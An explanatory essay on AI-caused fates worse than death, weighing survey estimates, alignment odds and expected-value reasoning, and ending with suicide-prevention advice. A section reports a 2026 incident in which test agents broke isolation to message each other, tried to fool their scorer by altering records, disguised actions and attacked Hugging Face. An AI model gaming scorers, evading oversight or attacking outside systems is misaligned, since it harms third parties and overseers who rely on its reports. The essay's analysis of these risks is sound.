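Arbital calls a fate worse than death "a much smaller target" than extinction. An AI would keep people in lasting misery only if its goal involved living people, could not be met with imitations of them, and was either helped or not hindered by their misery. Few of the goals a machine could have meet all these conditions. The article says only that such outcomes seem to be narrow special cases, adding "we sure hope so", and does not claim to prove it.

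Critics reply that developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Companies train AI on human writing and human approval, so its goals are more likely to involve people than randomly chosen ones would be. That raises the chance that a small error in those goals would lead to an outcome worse than death, though nobody knows by how much. Even so, many slightly wrong ideas of a good life would give people a strange or dull existence rather than a miserable one.

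Some people find reassurance in a different argument. An aligned AI would keep everyone alive, they reason, and a misaligned one almost never would. If people are still alive after a superintelligence takes control, it is therefore probably aligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of alignment is 20% and that a misaligned AI spares people 5% of the time:

aligned, and people survive = 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

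misaligned, and people survive = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

The AI is then aligned in five out of six futures with survivors. But if a misaligned AI spares people half the time, the chance that the AI is misaligned and people survive rises to 0.40, and the AI is misaligned in two thirds of the futures with survivors. Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of everyone is much closer to this second case. The argument also assumes that an aligned AI serves people who wish others well. Even where the argument fails, many survivors would lack freedom but not be miserable.

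### Few agents want lasting suffering

Very good futures may be as rare among possible futures as very bad ones, but many powerful people and companies are trying to bring about the good ones, while hardly anyone is trying to fill the future with misery. Lasting misery is also useless for most purposes, so an AI with some other goal would seldom cause it to achieve that goal.

If one person can gain complete control, the number of cruel people matters less than how common the wish for endless punishment is among people who might gain that control. The survey on eternal punishment did not measure this, and nobody else has.

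Sharing power would reduce the danger considerably. Suppose each possible ruler has a 1 in 20 chance of being willing to impose such a punishment. If three rulers must all agree, and their attitudes are independent, the chance falls to 1 in 8,000. The protection would be weaker in practice, because allies often choose one another for thinking alike. But one unwilling person with a veto could still prevent the punishment.

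### The decline of cruelty

Over the past few centuries, many countries have outlawed torture and begun to prosecute cruelty towards children, animals, prisoners and people with mental illness. Optimists expect this to continue, arguing that individuals with little power commit the most extreme cruelty today, while powerful institutions mostly try to stop it. Some governments still torture prisoners, but they usually deny it, which suggests that they expect condemnation. People also have a selfish reason to support a ban on torture, since they might otherwise become victims, and better monitoring could make the ban easier to enforce.

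But a few centuries is a short time, and the camps of the twentieth century show that the trend can reverse. A regime could also use the same monitoring technology against its opponents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth, even though it has plausibly improved the average human life. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* claims more broadly that "cruelty scales with capability".

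The record is more mixed than that slogan suggests. Rich democracies have far more power over their prisoners than medieval kings did, and generally treat them much better. Factory farming, the essay's main example of industrial-scale suffering, harms animals whose interests most people give little weight. This is a good reason to worry about digital minds, whose interests people might also disregard, but a weaker reason to expect lasting misery for people now alive.

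*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that aligning AI with today's values could make present failings permanent before moral progress can correct them. Tomasik is cautiously hopeful about the next few decades. He argues on the website Reducing Suffering that human brains are similar and that basic instincts will probably prevent the worst changes in human values. He finds it hard to imagine that most people will soon want to create as much suffering as possible. A near-miss AI might lack those instincts, so moral progress among humans offers less protection if humans lose control.

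### Training AI to be harmless

AI companies train and test their models to be helpful and harmless, partly because few customers would pay for a cruel one. A developer that notices malice has good reason to retrain the model. Over many generations of models, this selection should make deliberate cruelty rarer than it would otherwise be.

Near misses are the main reason for doubt. Reducing Suffering illustrates them with a story in which Anthony, who campaigns for animals, persuades Briana to care about their suffering. She concludes that wild animals lead terrible lives and campaigns to reduce their habitats, which horrifies him. If she had collected stamps instead, she would have done no harm by his standards. Tomasik expects a sufficiently capable AI to understand what its makers meant, but it might not care.

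Developers can correct only the behaviour they notice. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it has more power or when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Training can also introduce hostility by accident, as it did in experiments on emergent misalignment.

### Threats against those who care

An AI might hurt people even if it doesn't value suffering for its own sake. It could threaten to harm them unless another AI that cares about people gave up resources, much as a kidnapper threatens a hostage to get money from the family. Such a threat works only if its target cares about the victims. A paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips, would give up nothing to save them. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* concludes that aligning just one AI could, in a sense, do more harm than good, because it would give other AIs a reason to hurt people.

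Many things would have to happen before such a threat led to lasting suffering. Developers would have to succeed in aligning one AI, and a rival would have to appear before that AI gained control. The rival would have to choose to make the threat, the aligned AI would have to refuse, and the rival would have to carry out the threat and keep doing so. If the hostages were simulated, the rival might also have to convince the aligned AI that they were conscious.

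Some theorists think that competent agents would stop before the last of these steps. Suppose a successful threat would bring the rival 100 units of resources, and carrying out a refused one would cost it 1. If the target gives in with probability y, and the rival always carries out refused threats, the threat is worth:

100y − (1 − y) = 101y − 1

If the target never gives in, y is 0 and the rival loses 1 by making the threat. Rivals should therefore not threaten an AI that they know will always refuse. Once the AI has refused, hurting the hostages only wastes resources, unless the rival wants to make its future threats more believable.

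By the same formula, the threat becomes worthwhile once y exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, so the rival might try it if it even slightly suspected that the target's refusal was a bluff. Groups of intelligent people have often misjudged each other's bluffs, even after long deliberation. Two AIs could do the same, particularly if each committed itself to a strategy before knowing what the other had done. They might also agree that a bargain would be better than a fight but disagree about how to divide the gains.

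AIs could also threaten people directly. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* compares rival AIs to Hernán Cortés, who used torture to subdue the Aztecs while competing with other Spaniards for the conquest. AIs competing for human workers might use terror in the same way, though it would have no use once machines replaced the workers.

The essay also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that AI models tend to do better when users threaten them. It speculates that an AI could learn from human writing that threats are effective. Even if Brin is right, a model that responds to threats will not necessarily make them.

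### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with Greenblatt from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

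In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave messages for other agents, from which they were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

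Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up this check. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, such as by replacing the target software or altering their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, and none of the aims described in the report involved making anyone suffer.

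This fits the idea that an AI is unlikely to end up with cruelty as a goal. The agents harmed a company because it had information they wanted, much as an indifferent AI might harm people for their land or energy. An agent that cares only about a test score has no reason to keep people alive in misery. The result would be more worrying if the score depended on people, because an AI rewarded for human approval might try to control the people who gave it. Even then, their misery would raise its score only if it helped to make them obey.

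The agents' motives offer little reassurance about other dangers. Many joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also records that one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months AI agents will probably be able to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company, and thinks it plausible that this could lead to a takeover. Her warning is about loss of control, which could end in extinction, a comfortable but powerless life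 for humans, or something worse than death.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation was also limited because they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and because their data omitted some relevant activity. In about 7% of the records they examined, an agent had at some point disguised what it was doing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations of such incidents to establish whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused its behaviour. The incident is evidence about only one set of agents during one week, and a much more capable AI might have different goals, or reach more harmful conclusions about how to achieve the same ones.

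### Published estimates

AI researchers have mostly been surveyed about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction from advanced AI, or 10% on one version of the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the question covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowered people could be kept in lasting misery or could live pleasantly, and the estimates don't separate the two cases.

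The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed AI was an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in two ways, using four different questions, and got similar answers each time. The wording of any one question is therefore less likely to have produced the result. But all four could share the assumption Dietterich objected to, and researchers can agree with each other and still be bad at predicting something that has never happened.

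Estimates of astronomical suffering are much vaguer. Sotala and Gloor offer only their comparison with extinction, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) says, also without a figure, that people often underestimate the danger. One advocate puts the probability at a tenth of the chance that several rival AIs emerge at once, but calls this a wild guess. The same advocate thinks the worst cases will probably not involve people now alive, or any biological beings. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says "We don't know how likely s-risks are", partly because people define them differently.

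| Source | Event | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or something similar, from AI | Survey of AI researchers | Median 5%, or 10% on one question |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering on an astronomical scale | Possible routes and historical parallels | Comparable to extinction, no figure |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Astronomical suffering | General judgement | Unknown |
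| Greenblatt, 2025 | Deaths if an AI takes over | Personal judgement, by cause of death | About half of everyone, with no figure for worse fates |
| Habryka, 2026 | Putin's considered values would fill the universe with people to terrorise | Personal judgement | Below 10%, if he ruled and had reflected |

None of these sources gives a probability that people now alive will be kept in lasting misery. Tomasik's figure of one in a million is an illustrative break-even point, not an estimate of that probability.

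Michael Aird compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2023. He warns that the estimates are not very independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures or discussed the subject together. Five similar estimates may therefore be little more informative than one. Aird adds that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating.

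People sometimes estimate the probability of such outcomes by giving every unknown step a 50% chance. If an AI must first be able to suffer and then want revenge, this gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But someone could divide the same story into six steps, including gaining power, choosing to keep people alive and never changing its mind, which gives 0.5 to the power of six, or about 1.6%. The answers differ only because the number of steps does, so neither measures the risk. In online discussions, people have changed their guesses by a factor of thousands after one new argument.

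### The arithmetic of a gamble

People frightened by this subject sometimes treat staying alive as a bet. Let death count as 0, a good future as g and a terrible one as −b, where g and b measure how the years ahead would go for one person. Futures in which AI kills everyone also count as 0, so they do not affect the total. Living on is the worse bet only if:

p(terrible) × b > p(good) × g

Dividing both sides gives:

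p(terrible) ÷ p(good) > g ÷ b

If the terrible future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, it outweighs the good one in expected value only if it is more than a tenth as likely. With a 50% chance of a good future, that means a chance above 5%. If the terrible future is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.05%. No one has evidence that the real chance is near 5%, or can measure it precisely enough to tell whether it is above 0.05%.

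A ratio of 1,000 is also harder to justify than it may seem. Suppose a good future is fifty years worth +1 each. A terrible one would be 1,000 times as bad if it lasted 50,000 years at −1 each. But technology that could keep someone alive that long in misery could also give them 50,000 good years. Then g and b are both 50,000, and the bet is bad only if the terrible future is more likely than the good one. A large ratio therefore requires bad years to be much worse than good years are good, because longer lives can raise g as much as b.

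Pain may be stronger than pleasure in humans because a serious injury could reduce our ancestors' chances of reproducing more than any one pleasure could increase them. But this describes present brains, and a good future might include ways to make people's lives much better than they can now imagine. No experiment has settled whether even that much happiness could make up for extreme suffering. Some people believe no amount could, while others think the two can balance, and that suffering only seems incomparably larger because it is easier to imagine.

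If b has no upper limit, then however small the chance of a terrible future, someone can imagine one bad enough to outweigh every other consideration. A guess of one in a trillion would be enough if b were more than a trillion times g, and a guess a thousand times smaller would be enough if b were a thousand times larger. The result then depends on how bad a future someone imagines, and evidence about AI hardly matters.

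By the same reasoning, someone who imagines unlimited happiness can conclude that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any danger. If the possible good and the possible harm are both infinite, the calculation subtracts infinity from infinity and has no answer. This reasoning can support opposite choices depending on which extreme a person imagines, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

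In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and threatens to cause enormous harm by magic if the person refuses. If harm can count without limit, the stranger can always threaten a harm large enough to make handing over the wallet look reasonable. Most people think this shows a fault in the reasoning, not that they should hand over the wallet.

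Proposed remedies include capping how much any outcome can count, ignoring chances below a certain level, and treating a claim as less likely the more extreme it is. Each has difficulties. For example, someone who ignores every tiny chance may overlook many small risks that add up to a large one. But people don't need a complete theory to see that a guess of one in a billion is unreliable when the reasoning behind it is much more likely than that to contain a mistake.

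Daniel's defence of research on s-risks does not depend on such tiny chances. A government or research group can spend money on preventing a risk of unknown size, just as cities prepare for floods that may never come. Research can reduce the danger for everyone and leaves people free to change course if they are wrong.

### Why this is no reason for anyone to die

The calculation cannot show that death would be better than living, because nobody knows the chance of a terrible future, how bad it would be for a particular person, or how good the alternatives might be. Putting guesses into a formula makes them look more exact without making them more reliable.

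The formula also leaves out much of what a person would lose by dying. It compares distant futures and omits the ordinary years before them, with their friendships, work and pleasures. It also omits the grief of the people left behind and the good that the person might do, such as helping to make AI safer or supporting limits on what any ruler could order it to do.

Today's uncertainty is temporary. Researchers will learn more about AI systems' goals, developers can change how they build these systems, and governments can prevent one person from gaining complete control. Death is permanent, but people who stay alive can learn from these developments, revise their fears and share in whatever goes well.

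Fear can make a remote possibility feel like a present threat. A vivid thought can speed up the heartbeat and tense the muscles, and reading more about the subject often prolongs the reaction. Taking a break from it, sleeping regularly and spending time with other people usually help more than trying again to work out the odds. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should talk to someone they trust, a doctor or a crisis line now, without waiting to settle the argument about AI. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, they can call Samaritans free on 116 123.
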